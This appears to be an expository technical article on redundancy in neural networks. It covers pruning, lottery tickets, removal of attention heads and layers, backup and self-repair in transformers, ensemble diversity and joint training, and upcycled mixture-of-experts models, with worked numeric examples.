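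Casper and colleagues found that, with two exceptions, each doubling of the width more than doubled the number of surplus units. The exceptions were redundant units in Inception-v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and prunable units in a ResNet that had memorised random labels. The number of working units also rose, but more slowly than the width. For example, if a layer of 100 units has 50 surplus ones and each doubling multiplies that number by 2.2, a layer of 200 has 110 surplus units and a layer of 400 has 242. The surplus share rises from 50% to about 60%, and the number of working units rises from 50 to 158.

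The starting weights influenced whether surplus units were prunable or redundant. When networks differed only in the variance of those weights, variances that produced more prunable units as width increased tended to produce fewer redundant ones. The shape of the distribution from which the weights were drawn mattered little. Dropout, weight decay and random alterations of the training images had only modest effects, even when combined. Deeper layers did not consistently have more surplus units than shallow ones.

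A high count of prunable units does not explain why the network can spare them. The removed units may have been idle, or the remaining units may have carried enough of the same signal to leave most answers unchanged. A tolerance of 20% is also generous, although limiting changed answers is stricter than limiting lost accuracy. If pruning makes a network get five new images right and five others wrong, its accuracy stays the same, but ten of its answers have changed.

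More recently, researchers have tried to predict which units a network can lose with little harm. In *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, Yongyu Wang (2026) scores each unit by how much its similarity to neighbouring units changes when the activation function is applied. Removing groups of high-scoring units from a small digit-recognition network reduced accuracy by 0.72 percentage points more than removing low-scoring groups. The test involved no retraining, so it shows that low-scoring units mattered less at the moment of removal, but not whether they had copies. The larger compression experiments in the same paper, including those on language models, end with fine-tuning, so the fourth explanation could also apply to their results.

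### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether the small network left after pruning could have learned the task by itself. They trained a network, deleted the smallest weights in each layer, and reset the surviving weights to their values from before training. Then they trained the reduced network and repeated the cycle. Removing 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds.

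Frankle and Carbin found that a small fully connected network trained on MNIST learned faster as they removed weights, up to a point. With 21% of its weights, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5%, it was about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network, and its accuracy did not fall back to the full network's level until only 3.6% of the weights remained. These gains depended on the weights' starting values. When they gave the 21% network new random starting values, it took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. They called the successful combination of connections and starting values a winning ticket.

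"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" proposes that a large, randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. The paper also conjectures, without testing this, that gradient descent finds and trains such a subnetwork. If so, larger networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. Medler and Dawson's redundant networks benefit similarly from having several independent starts.

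Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, questioned the importance of the inherited weights. They compared pruned networks that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained a little further, with networks of the same shape trained from new random weights. The table gives some of their accuracies, in per cent. The networks in the last column trained for longer to make up for using less computation in each pass.

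| Network and data | What pruning removed | Full network | Pruned and fine-tuned | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Whole filters | 93.63 | 93.41 | 93.78 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Whole filters | 73.31 | 72.29 | 72.91 |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | Half of all filters | 70.84 | 68.62 | 71.18 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of individual weights | 76.15 | 76.09 | 74.91 |

Liu and colleagues found that the inherited weights brought no advantage when pruning removed whole filters, but did help on ImageNet when it removed scattered individual weights. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) examines whether the finding about filters would hold in a strictly controlled comparison with a better learning rate for fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues had mostly fine-tuned at the lowest rate from the original training, a common practice that may have put the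 inherited weights at a disadvantage.

"Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning" attributes its disagreement with Frankle and Carbin to the step size. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 80% of its weights removed, the original starting values gave 90.9% accuracy and new random ones gave 89.7% at a step size of 0.01. At 0.1, the figures were 91.8% and 91.7%. The original starting values therefore helped only at the smaller step size, where both versions were less accurate. They did not help at either step size when pruning removed whole filters.

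Neither study shows that the removed weights were copies. Both methods mostly select weights or filters by size, which does not indicate duplication. Suppose a layer contains two exact duplicates with outgoing weights of 0.4 each and a third unit, with no duplicate, whose outgoing weight is 0.1. If their incoming weights are of similar size, pruning by size removes the third unit before either duplicate. The retraining in both studies also lets the remaining weights compensate for those removed. A small network's success shows that the task does not require the large one, but it does not show what the large network's extra weights were doing.

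Pruning can still suggest where to look for copies. When Liu and colleagues removed 60% of the filters in a VGG-16, their method kept nearly all the filters in the third to sixth layers, but on average only between 48 and 217 of the 512 filters in each of the last six. Chen and colleagues found that the share of distinct units in the same kind of network fell where the width doubles to 512. The two results are consistent, though the filters that pruning removed may have vanished instead of merging.

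### Attention heads in translation models

In language models, researchers can remove larger parts, such as attention heads. Most language models are transformers, which have these heads in their layers. For each word, a head assigns weights to the words it can draw on and outputs a weighted average of their representations. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so some could be duplicates.

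In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from an English-to-French translation model. Its encoder, the half that reads the English sentence, has six layers of 16 heads. The full model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 96 encoder heads, only eight changed the score significantly when removed alone, and four of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 points.

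In most layers, the best of the 16 heads was enough on its own. But the translation score fell by 13.56 points when the last layer of encoder–decoder attention, which connects the translation to the source sentence, was reduced to one head. The team also tested BERT on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Cutting any one of its layers from 12 heads to one lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

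Removing heads from all layers at once gave a less favourable result. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, before performance fell noticeably. Performance fell sharply when more heads were removed. Most of the heads that appeared dispensable could be removed only while others remained.

This is clearest in the encoder. Adding up the effects of removing each of the 96 heads alone predicts that removing them all would raise the score by about 2.6 BLEU points, but the model scored only around 30 with 20% of them left. Removing heads together did much more harm than the sum of the single removals, which rules out the explanation that all the heads were useless and is consistent with heads sharing work or backing each other up. However, BLEU need not fall in proportion to the lost signal. Heads with different functions could produce the same pattern if the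 model tolerates a few small errors but not many at once.

Far more heads can be removed if the model is retrained. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) attached a gate to each encoder head of an English–Russian model and added a penalty for every open gate, so the model learned which gates to close as it continued training. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads this way lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15 points. When Michel and colleagues removed a similar share of encoder heads without retraining, the score fell by about six points. The two studies used different languages, models and selection methods, but retraining probably accounts for part of the gap.

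The last heads removed from Voita and colleagues' model had consistent and often recognisable linguistic roles. A theoretical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a simple explanation. If the data contain F hidden features and the model has H heads, roughly H − F heads can be removed without much loss, leaving one for each feature. Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, so a head still attends to something when nothing is relevant, and its output is noise. This might be why removing a few heads improved the French translations.

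Surplus heads develop during training. Michel and colleagues repeated the joint removal at different stages in a smaller German–English model. After one or two passes through the data, the score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, regardless of which were removed first. By the tenth pass, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its score. Evidently, the early network depended on most of its heads about equally, and differences in their importance developed later.

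### Removing whole layers

A transformer layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network. Deleting a layer therefore removes only its own contribution from that total. Earlier layers' outputs still reach the later layers, but as part of a changed input.

Large language models can lose many layers in this way. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed the consecutive block of layers that changed its input least, then briefly fine-tuned the model. Some models could lose up to about half of their layers before their question-answering accuracy collapsed. *What Matters in Transformers?* (2024), by Shwai He and colleagues, reports that Llama-2-70B lost 2.4% of its performance when they removed half of its attention layers.

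Neither result shows that the layers are copies. A layer that barely changes the running total is closer to idle than duplicated, and in Gromov and colleagues' experiments the fine-tuning could repair some of the damage. Multiple-choice questions can also miss damage, because the model only has to rank the right answer above a few others. A small loss of signal may leave that ranking intact but still spoil a long answer, where each word depends on the ones before it.

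### Backup heads

Kevin Wang and colleagues found a clear case of backup in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Three heads, which they called name movers, copy that name to the output.

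Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all three name movers with its average over other sentences (third row of the table at the start of the section). The model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%. Several other heads, which had contributed little before, began copying the name. An experimenter who looked only at the first removal would have concluded that name movers hardly matter.

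Dropout cannot fully explain why later layers compensate for removed parts, though it may contribute in GPT-2, which was trained with it. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a language model trained without dropout, and later layers still partly compensated. Ordinary training can therefore produce this kind of repair without randomly disabling parts of the network.

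An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, published in 2024, Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on a task that one induction head could solve. Several formed anyway, and their contributions added up, which makes them closer to duplicates that share the work from the start than to a main head with a backup.

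### Repair without a second copy

A network can recover from a removal even when no other part does the same job. McGrath and colleagues found that some late layers normally lower the score of the word that earlier layers favour most. If a head adds 3 to a word's score and a later layer subtracts a third of that, the net contribution is 2. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The later layer seems to have repaired a third of the head's direct effect, even though it never carried the head's signal.

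Normalisation has a similar effect. Before a transformer scores the possible next words, it divides the running total by a measure of its overall size. Suppose a word has a raw score of 10, of which one head supplies 2, and the size is also 10, so the final score is 1. Removing the head lowers the raw score to 8, which would give a final score of 0.8 if the size stayed the same. But the head also contributed to the size. If the size falls to 9.5, the final score is 0.84, so dividing the remaining contributions by a smaller number offsets about a fifth of the loss.

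Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda measured these effects in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes, and tested the models on ordinary text instead of one type of sentence. Repair was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly between passages. Sometimes the models overcorrected. The change in normalisation alone could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. Small groups of neurons provided some of the rest by cancelling less of the signal once the head was gone.

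An experimenter looking for a backup should therefore correct for normalisation first, since it makes every remaining part look slightly more active.

### Removing features in threes

If two parts back each other up, removing both should do more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tested combinations of up to three features and found that removing them together did less harm than the sum.

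The model, Geneformer, is a transformer that takes in the gene activity of a single cell. Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders to separate its internal activity into features, many of which correspond to known biological processes. He selected eight groups of three features, mostly from the same process, and removed them in every possible combination while the model processed 200 cells. He measured how far each removal shifted features in a late layer.

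Removing two features together had 0.74 times the sum of their individual effects, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. If each feature alone has an effect of 1, removing two has an effect of 1.48 and removing three has an effect of 1.77, so the third adds only about 0.29. In 4,703 of 5,000 measurements on late features, the joint effect was smaller than the sum, and in only seven was it larger.

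Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that deepens as more features are removed, with each feature carrying a copy of the same information. The features' effects do overlap, but the results don't establish that one feature protects the model from the loss of another. If one part were a backup for the other, removing either alone would have almost no effect and removing both would have a large one, so the ratio would be far above 1. Duplicates that simply share a signal would give a ratio of 1, at least if the late features respond in proportion to that signal.

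A chain fits the results better. Each group contains one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, so the earlier features may act partly through the later ones. In a pure chain, removing any one feature does as much damage as removing them all, so the ratio is 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for groups of three. The measured ratios lie between those values and 1, which would be consistent with a chain in which some of the earlier features' effects bypass the later ones. The results could also reflect a limit on how far a late feature can shift, since it cannot fall any further once it has switched off. Removing three features from the same layer would rule out the chain as an explanation, but not the limit.

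### Corrupted inputs and rare classes

Pruning can make a network much less accurate on one class while barely changing its average accuracy. If a class makes up 1% of the test images and pruning lowers accuracy on that class from 80% to 40%, average accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, assuming accuracy on the other classes stays the same.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, first published in 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues found this kind of uneven damage in pruned image networks. The networks' overall accuracy had barely changed, but they did much worse on certain classes and on unusual examples, and they were more sensitive to corrupted images than the full networks. When Nanda and colleagues removed neurons from pretrained networks, most of the lost accuracy was also in a few classes.

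Merging exact duplicates would not change a network's output on any input, so damage on blurred photographs or rare classes is evidence that the removed parts were not exact duplicates. They may still have been functionally redundant on common inputs.

Michel and colleagues saw a hint of the same problem in translation when they repeated the single removals on a second English–French test set from a different domain. The effects of removing a head on the two sets were positively correlated (above 0.5), so important heads tended to be important on both. But scores varied much more on the second set, so a head that looks dispensable on familiar text may matter more on text from another domain.

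Pruning does not always make networks less robust. In *A Winning Hand* (2021), James Diffenderfer and colleagues compared several pruning methods on corrupted images. Methods similar to Frankle and Carbin's sometimes produced small networks that were at least as accurate as the full network on both clean and corrupted images, while conventional pruning followed by fine-tuning tended to lower accuracy on corrupted ones. The number of weights removed therefore doesn't reliably predict the loss of robustness, which also depends on which weights are removed and how the network is trained afterward.

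Removing similar units may even help a network tolerate small changes to its weights. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull or a butterfly. They repeatedly found pairs of units with similar activity, deleted one unit from each pair at random and fine-tuned the rest. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343. They then changed the remaining weights one at a time and used a vision–language model to judge whether the picture was still recognisable.

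Pruning by similarity always left some weights that passed this test, while three other pruning methods left none. All four methods left the same number of weights, so the difference came from which connections they kept and how those connections were trained. The test relies on an automatic judge and a few very small networks, and because the networks were fine-tuned after each round, the deleted units need not have been true copies.

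## When do copies specialise apart?

RoyChowdhury and colleagues followed a network during training and found that groups of similar filters gradually became more distinct. This is specialisation, in which parts that begin alike come to do different jobs. It is easiest to study in ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, because researchers can compare the members' individual predictions.

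### What an ensemble gains from disagreement

Suppose two networks predict 0.8 and 1.4 when the right answer is 1. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. An ensemble that averages their predictions gives 1.1, so its squared error is only 0.01. The difference of 0.09 is the networks' disagreement, the average squared distance between their predictions and the ensemble's. Both predictions are 0.3 away from 1.1, and 0.3² is 0.09.

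The same subtraction works for any number of members. Let fᵢ be the prediction of member i, f̄ the ensemble's prediction and y the right answer. Then fᵢ − y is the sum of fᵢ − f̄ and f̄ − y. Squaring this sum and averaging over the members gives

average of (fᵢ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)².

The cross terms vanish because the differences fᵢ − f̄ add up to zero. The ensemble's error is therefore the members' average error minus their disagreement. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023), Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues credit this identity to Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby, and give a version that also covers the usual classification losses.

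Identical copies always give the same output, so an ensemble of them is no better than one member. If the members' errors have variance v and correlation r, the earlier variance formula gives an expected disagreement of v(1 − r)(1 − 1/n) for n members, which is zero when r = 1.

However, more disagreement reduces the ensemble's error only if the members' average error grows by less than the disagreement does. Predictions of 0.6 and 1.6 disagree by 0.25 instead of 0.09, but their average error is 0.26, so the ensemble's error is still 0.01.

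### Why separately trained networks disagree

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image networks of the same design on the same data from different random starting weights. The final weight vectors of any two networks were almost at right angles. This is only weak evidence that the networks learned different functions, because reordering a network's hidden units also changes its weight vector without changing its function. Fort and colleagues therefore also compared predictions, and found that networks with different starting weights disagreed much more often than snapshots of one network taken at different times during its training.

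One way to seek variety with less compute is to alter the weights of a single trained network, for instance by switching off random units or moving the weights in random directions. In one study, the altered networks made predictions similar to the original's. The study also compared networks' predictions on photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen in training. On a scale where identical predictions score zero, independently trained networks scored 0.384, while several ways of drawing networks from a single training run scored between 0.034 and 0.155.

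Ordinary training runs differ in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. When Fort and colleagues varied these separately, both made the predictions differ, but the starting weights mattered more. Runs with the same starting weights and batches always learned exactly the same function on one type of chip, but their predictions differed on another, presumably because training amplified tiny rounding differences. Whole networks thus behave like duplicate units, which stay identical when they receive equal gradients.

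A difference introduced late in training may have little effect. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites a 2020 result by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues on training runs that differ only in the order and random alteration of their images. If the runs split after a certain point early in training, the loss does not rise much along a straight line between their final weights. Networks close to a single run also made similar predictions in Fort and colleagues' experiments, so copying a nearly finished network and training the copies on different batches would probably produce a weak ensemble.

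Networks trained from separate starts do not make fully independent errors either. Suppose two networks each classify 90% of images correctly into ten classes, and the networks' mistakes are unrelated. One network is right and the other wrong on 18% of images, and both are wrong in different ways on another 0.9%, so they disagree on 18.9%. Real networks disagreed less than this kind of calculation predicts, so they shared some of their mistakes.

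### Several features that each suffice

Networks with different starting weights can still make the same predictions, especially if they all fit the training data perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, propose that images often contain several features, each enough to identify the class. A network can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, but a photograph from the front may not show the wheels.

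In the simplest example, a class has two features, A and B. Both appear in 80% of its images, only A in 10% and only B in the other 10%. Each image also contains a feature from another class, a tenth as strong. The random starting weights determine whether a network learns A or B first.

If the network learns feature A, it classifies 90% of the class's images correctly, and those images then add almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few to teach it feature B, so it memorises them by their accidental details. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training images but only 90% on new ones.

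This resembles winner-takes-all between parallel pathways, because learning the first feature removes the error that would have driven the learning of the second. In an ensemble, each network reduces its own error, so different networks can learn different features. If A and B are equally likely, the chance that all n networks learn the same one is 2^(1−n), or about 6% for five networks and 0.2% for ten. When a new image shows only B, the networks that learned B respond strongly, while the others respond at most to the weak trace. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a more general version for two-layer networks with many classes, in which a large enough ensemble cuts the error roughly fiftyfold.

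Their experiments fit this account. Ten ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-100 had an average accuracy of 71.66%, and their ensemble reached 76.85%. The single networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and their accuracies varied by only about 0.4 points, so the gain did not come just from making up for a few failed runs. On artificial inputs drawn from normal distributions, ensembles did not improve accuracy, even though single networks varied more than on CIFAR-100. Different starting weights therefore helped only when the data contained different features to learn.

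Allen-Zhu and Li also tested networks that received only part of the evidence. They used a trained network's intermediate layer as the input to new networks, first with all its channels and then with an eighth of them. In one design, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.09% to 70.84%, but that of ensembles fell only from 80.33% to 78.75%. Other networks in the ensemble could evidently still use much of the information that a single network had lost.

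A single network can learn more of the features if its training requires it. Distillation trains a network to match an ensemble's scores for every class instead of just the correct label. In the example, those scores reflect weak traces of other classes, so a network has to detect both A and B to match them. A distilled ResNet-34 reached 73.74% on CIFAR-100, about two points more than an ordinary one. Averaging ten distilled networks raised accuracy by only two points, compared with five for ordinary networks. The distilled networks apparently shared more features, so averaging them added less.

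### Members trained together

Because an ensemble is meant to make a good average prediction, joint training minimises the error of that average. By the ensemble identity, this error equals the members' average error minus their disagreement, so joint training can reward members for disagreeing more even when they become less accurate individually.

If we add 5 to the earlier prediction of 0.8 and subtract 5 from the prediction of 1.4, they become 5.8 and −3.6, and their mean is still 1.1. The members' average error rises to 22.10 and their disagreement to 22.09, but the joint loss is still 0.01. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. The two tanh units with outgoing weights of 10.4 and −9.6 cancel in the same way.

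Jeffares and colleagues looked for collusion in ensembles that predicted numbers from four tabular data sets. Under joint training, the members' disagreement was often much larger than the ensemble's error. Subtracting each member's constant offset removed about half of this disagreement without changing the ensemble's predictions. Joint training also made the ensembles less robust to losing members. Removing random members sharply increased the error of jointly trained ensembles but hardly changed that of independently trained ones.

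Accuracy also fell. The table compares ensembles on new images. The CIFAR-100 row comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, and the other rows come from Jeffares and colleagues.

| Data and network | Members | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 10 | 76.85% | 68.88% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
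| ImageNet, SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |

On CIFAR-100, ten ResNet-34s trained jointly did worse than a single one, but with a much wider network, four jointly trained members reached 81.83%, slightly above the single network's 81.51%. The ImageNet figures need some caution because the members were probably not trained to their limit. Three separately trained ResNet-34s were no more accurate together than the single ResNet-34 in Liu and colleagues' pruning study, which reached 73.31%. Longer training might change the gap.

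The harmful cancellation must vary with the input, because constant offsets such as +5 and −5 cancel on new inputs just as they do on old ones and so cannot explain the poor accuracy. Training may balance two members so that their opposite errors cancel on a training image, but those errors need not cancel on a new image. Jeffares and colleagues did find a larger gap between training and test loss under joint training.

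Allen-Zhu and Li's example suggests another reason. Jointly trained members share a single error, so once one member has learned feature A, the error on most images is gone for all of them, leaving little training signal for any of them to learn feature B. When members are trained separately, each must solve the whole task, and their random starting weights lead some to use A and others B.

Jeffares and colleagues also trained ensembles on a mixture of the two losses, with weight β on the ensemble's error and 1 − β on the members' average error. If two otherwise identical members take offsets of +b and −b, this loss rises by (1 − β)b². Offsets of 5 therefore raise the loss by 2.5 when β = 0.9, but leave it unchanged when β = 1. This agrees with the experiments, where collusion typically appeared only as β approached 1. When β exceeds 1, the members can lower the loss without limit by moving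 further apart.

Joint training did help Medler and Dawson's redundant networks, but each copy still made errors that the others could correct. By contrast, a single ResNet-34 can fit CIFAR-100's training images on its own.

### Subnetworks that share weights

An ensemble of separate networks multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) fitted several ensemble members into one image network by changing only its input and output layers. During training, the network receives M different images at once and has M outputs, each trained to classify one of them. To classify a new image, the network receives M copies of it, and the average of the outputs is the final prediction. The changes to these layers added only 0.03% to the number of weights in the ResNet they used.

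The outputs need different images to specialise apart. When Havasi and colleagues gave a network several outputs but only one image at a time, the outputs made nearly identical predictions even though their weights started out different, because they could all use the same features in the last hidden layer. With separate images, features of the first image are useless for classifying the second, so each output has to rely on its own part of the network. The resulting subnetworks disagreed about as much as independently trained networks do.

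Havasi and colleagues checked whether the subnetworks used different units by changing one input image while holding the others fixed, and measuring how much each hidden unit's total varied. Almost every unit responded to only one of the images. The network had divided its hidden units into separate groups, although nothing in its design required this.

After training, the subnetworks provide useful redundancy because they all perform the same task on the same image, but with different units and partly different mistakes. Their number, M, is limited because each extra subnetwork leaves less capacity for the others, and the accuracy of individual subnetworks slowly declines as M grows. On ImageNet, where capacity was particularly tight, Havasi and colleagues sometimes gave the subnetworks the same image during training, which let them share some features and use the limited capacity better.

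### Copying units to widen a network

Engineers also make copies on purpose to enlarge a trained network without starting again. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) widens a layer by reversing the merging rule. It replaces a unit with two copies, each with half the original's outgoing weight, so the wider network starts with everything the smaller one has learned.

Exact copies would stay identical and waste the added width, so Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens add a little random noise to the weights of every copy except the first. Dropout makes the noise unnecessary, because it already gives the copies different gradients.

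They tested the method on Inception, an image network, by training a narrower version with about 30% of the usual weights in most layers and then widening it to the standard size. The widened network learned faster than one whose extra units had random weights. It also reached the same final accuracy as a standard network trained from scratch, but sooner.

The *Net2Net* experiment did not measure how far the copies moved apart. But if the standard network is more accurate than the narrow one, many of the copies must have separated, because a network of exact duplicates could do no better than the narrow network it came from. The noise makes separation possible but does not guarantee it, since Fukumizu and Amari showed that gradient descent can also pull near-copies back together.

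### Copied experts

Language-model developers copy larger parts. A transformer layer contains a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, several such networks, called experts, take its place, and a router chooses which of them process each token. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for input x, the layer outputs

g₁(x)E₁(x) + … + gₙ(x)Eₙ(x),

where the router sets all but the k largest weights gᵢ to zero and makes the rest add up to 1. With eight experts and k = 2, each token uses only a quarter of the experts, so the model can have many more weights without a matching increase in computation.

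*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) starts the experts as copies of the feedforward network in a trained dense model, which has no router. At first, the router's choice of experts doesn't affect the output, because the experts are identical and the router's weights add up to 1. After further training that used about half as much compute as the original training, the upcycled language and image models outperformed the original dense ones.

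Copies can begin to separate in a single training step. Suppose two experts each multiply their input by their own weight, both weights start at 0.8, and the router sends each token to only one expert. Expert 1 receives an input of 1 with a target of 1.5, and expert 2 receives an input of 2 with a target of 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is (output − target) × input.

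| | Output | Gradient | Weight after a step of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.8 | (0.8 − 1.5) × 1 = −0.7 | 0.87 |
| Expert 2 | 1.6 | (1.6 − 1) × 2 = 1.2 | 0.68 |

The two experts would have stayed identical if both had processed both tokens with equal router weights. Unequal router weights on a single token would have moved them in the same direction at different speeds, but sending them different tokens can move them in opposite directions.

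At the start, while the experts are identical, changing their router weights does not change the output, so the prediction loss gives the router no gradient. The router can learn which expert suits a token only once the experts differ. Until then, it assigns tokens by a random division, which may have little to do with any useful specialisation.

Experts copied from a well-trained dense model may gain little from being separate. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open mixture-of-experts model, suggests that the copied weights may already suit the dense model so well that they limit further exploration. OLMoE's developers compared this kind of copying, called upcycling, with training from scratch and decided not to use upcycling.

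### Re-initialising part of each copy

One remedy is to keep part of each copy and replace the rest. *Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) gives a random half of the hidden units in each expert new random weights with the same mean and spread as the old ones. It replaces all of a chosen unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so the other units remain intact. Any two experts then have about a quarter of the original units in common.

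Nakamura and colleagues compared this with other ways of initialising eight experts. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens and evaluated it on 12 tests in Japanese and English. The table gives average scores for models built from dense models with 152 million and 1.5 billion weights.

| Starting point of the experts | 152 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with the rest of the model random too | 16.6 | 34.5 |
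| Exact copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise added to half the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Copies with half the units re-initialised | 19.7 | 40.3 |
| Random, with the rest of the model copied | 18.9 | 38.9 |
| Copies first trained on different data | 18.5 | 38.6 |

In a model otherwise copied from a dense one, randomly initialised experts did better by the end of training than exact copies of the dense model's feedforward networks, even though they kept nothing those networks had learned. This held at both model sizes. Experts that kept half of the copied units and re-initialised the rest did better still. In shorter runs that compared other proportions, re-initialising 10% or 25% of the units did well early in training, but 50% later overtook both, while 75% and 100% discarded too much of what had been learned.

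The fully random model is not a fair comparison for the value of copying, because the other models started from a dense model already trained on a trillion tokens. The last row is also complicated, because its experts came from the original model and three versions of it trained further on Japanese, English or code, which took an extra 300 billion tokens. Nakamura and colleagues used each of these four sets of experts twice, so every expert still began with an identical copy. *Sparse Upcycling* (2024), which shares its short title with Komatsuzaki and colleagues' earlier paper, cites evidence that the advantage of training experts on different data before combining them shrinks as the combined model trains for longer.

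When the experts were exact copies and a rule balanced the load only across the whole model, the router kept choosing the same two experts in each layer and rarely or never used the others. When half the units were re-initialised, some experts came to handle mostly Japanese and others English or code, much as in the model trained from scratch.

Forcing the router to balance the load within each layer reduced the imbalance between exact copies but did not noticeably improve the loss or the test scores. This makes sense if the experts were still similar, because it then matters little which one processes a token. Receiving different tokens from the beginning had not made the copies different enough to be useful.

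### How similar are trained experts?

To shrink mixture-of-experts models, researchers often look for similar experts to remove or merge. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), some methods group experts that receive similar scores from the router, and others group those with similar average outputs. But experts with similar scores can process the same token differently, and experts with the same average output can differ on every token, so neither measure is enough to show that two experts are duplicates.

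*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compares removing experts with merging them into weighted averages. Removing a quarter of the experts from Qwen3-30B, a language model, did almost no harm on tasks that did not require generating text. Removing half did much more harm, lowering the score by 22.2 percentage points on writing domain descriptions and by 25 points on writing email templates. Removing experts beat merging them in most comparisons and changed the model's outputs less. Most of the damage appeared where exact wording or format mattered, which average benchmark scores did not show.

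Exact duplicates would give the opposite result, since merging them loses nothing. In the two-token example, the experts have separated, with weights of 0.87 and 0.68. Merging them gives 0.775, which changes the output for both tokens. Removing expert 2 and sending its token to expert 1 leaves the first token's output unchanged but doubles the change in the second. The total squared change is about 0.045 for merging and 0.144 for removal, so merging does less damage overall in this example. *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) mentions earlier reports that merging does better on multiple-choice questions and on predicting text, so the ranking evidently depends on the test.

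Merging also prevents the router from weighting the experts differently for each token. If two experts process the same tokens, the router may weight them 0.9 and 0.1 for one token and 0.1 and 0.9 for another. A merged expert applies one fixed mixture to both tokens, and no fixed mixture can reproduce both outputs unless the experts agree.

Even experts that compute the same function can be hard to merge. Suppose two experts each have two hidden units, one detecting A and the other B, but in opposite orders. Averaging their weights position by position gives two identical units that each detect a blend of A and B, so the merged expert can no longer distinguish A from B. *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (2025) criticises most merging methods for ignoring this misalignment. Upcycled experts should be less misaligned, because their units start in the same order.

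Poor results from merging therefore do not prove that the experts have different functions. Pruning a quarter of the experts is also inconclusive, because the test may never need the ones removed. The losses from pruning 50% are clearer evidence, since they show that the remaining experts could not fully replace the removed ones without retraining.

### A difference and a reason to use it

Copies separate only if something in their setup or training differs. Fort and colleagues' networks learned the same function when they had the same starting weights and the same batches. Different random starting weights were enough to separate ordinary ensemble members, and small amounts of noise were enough to separate copied units. Havasi and colleagues' subnetworks had different inputs and different target outputs. In upcycled models, the router sends each expert different tokens.

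Diverging must also lower the loss. Several outputs with different starting weights still made the same predictions when they could all use the same features. Exact copies of experts improved slowly because the original network had already learned to process every kind of token, and re-initialising half of each expert gave it something new to learn. In the teacher–student networks, the copies could lower the loss by learning different teacher units.

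How useful the differences between copies are depends on whether training reduces each copy's own error or only the error of their average. Each member of an independently trained ensemble is trained to solve the whole task, so disagreements between members usually come from different but workable solutions. When members are trained jointly, only their average has to be right, so individual members can make large errors that cancel on the training data.
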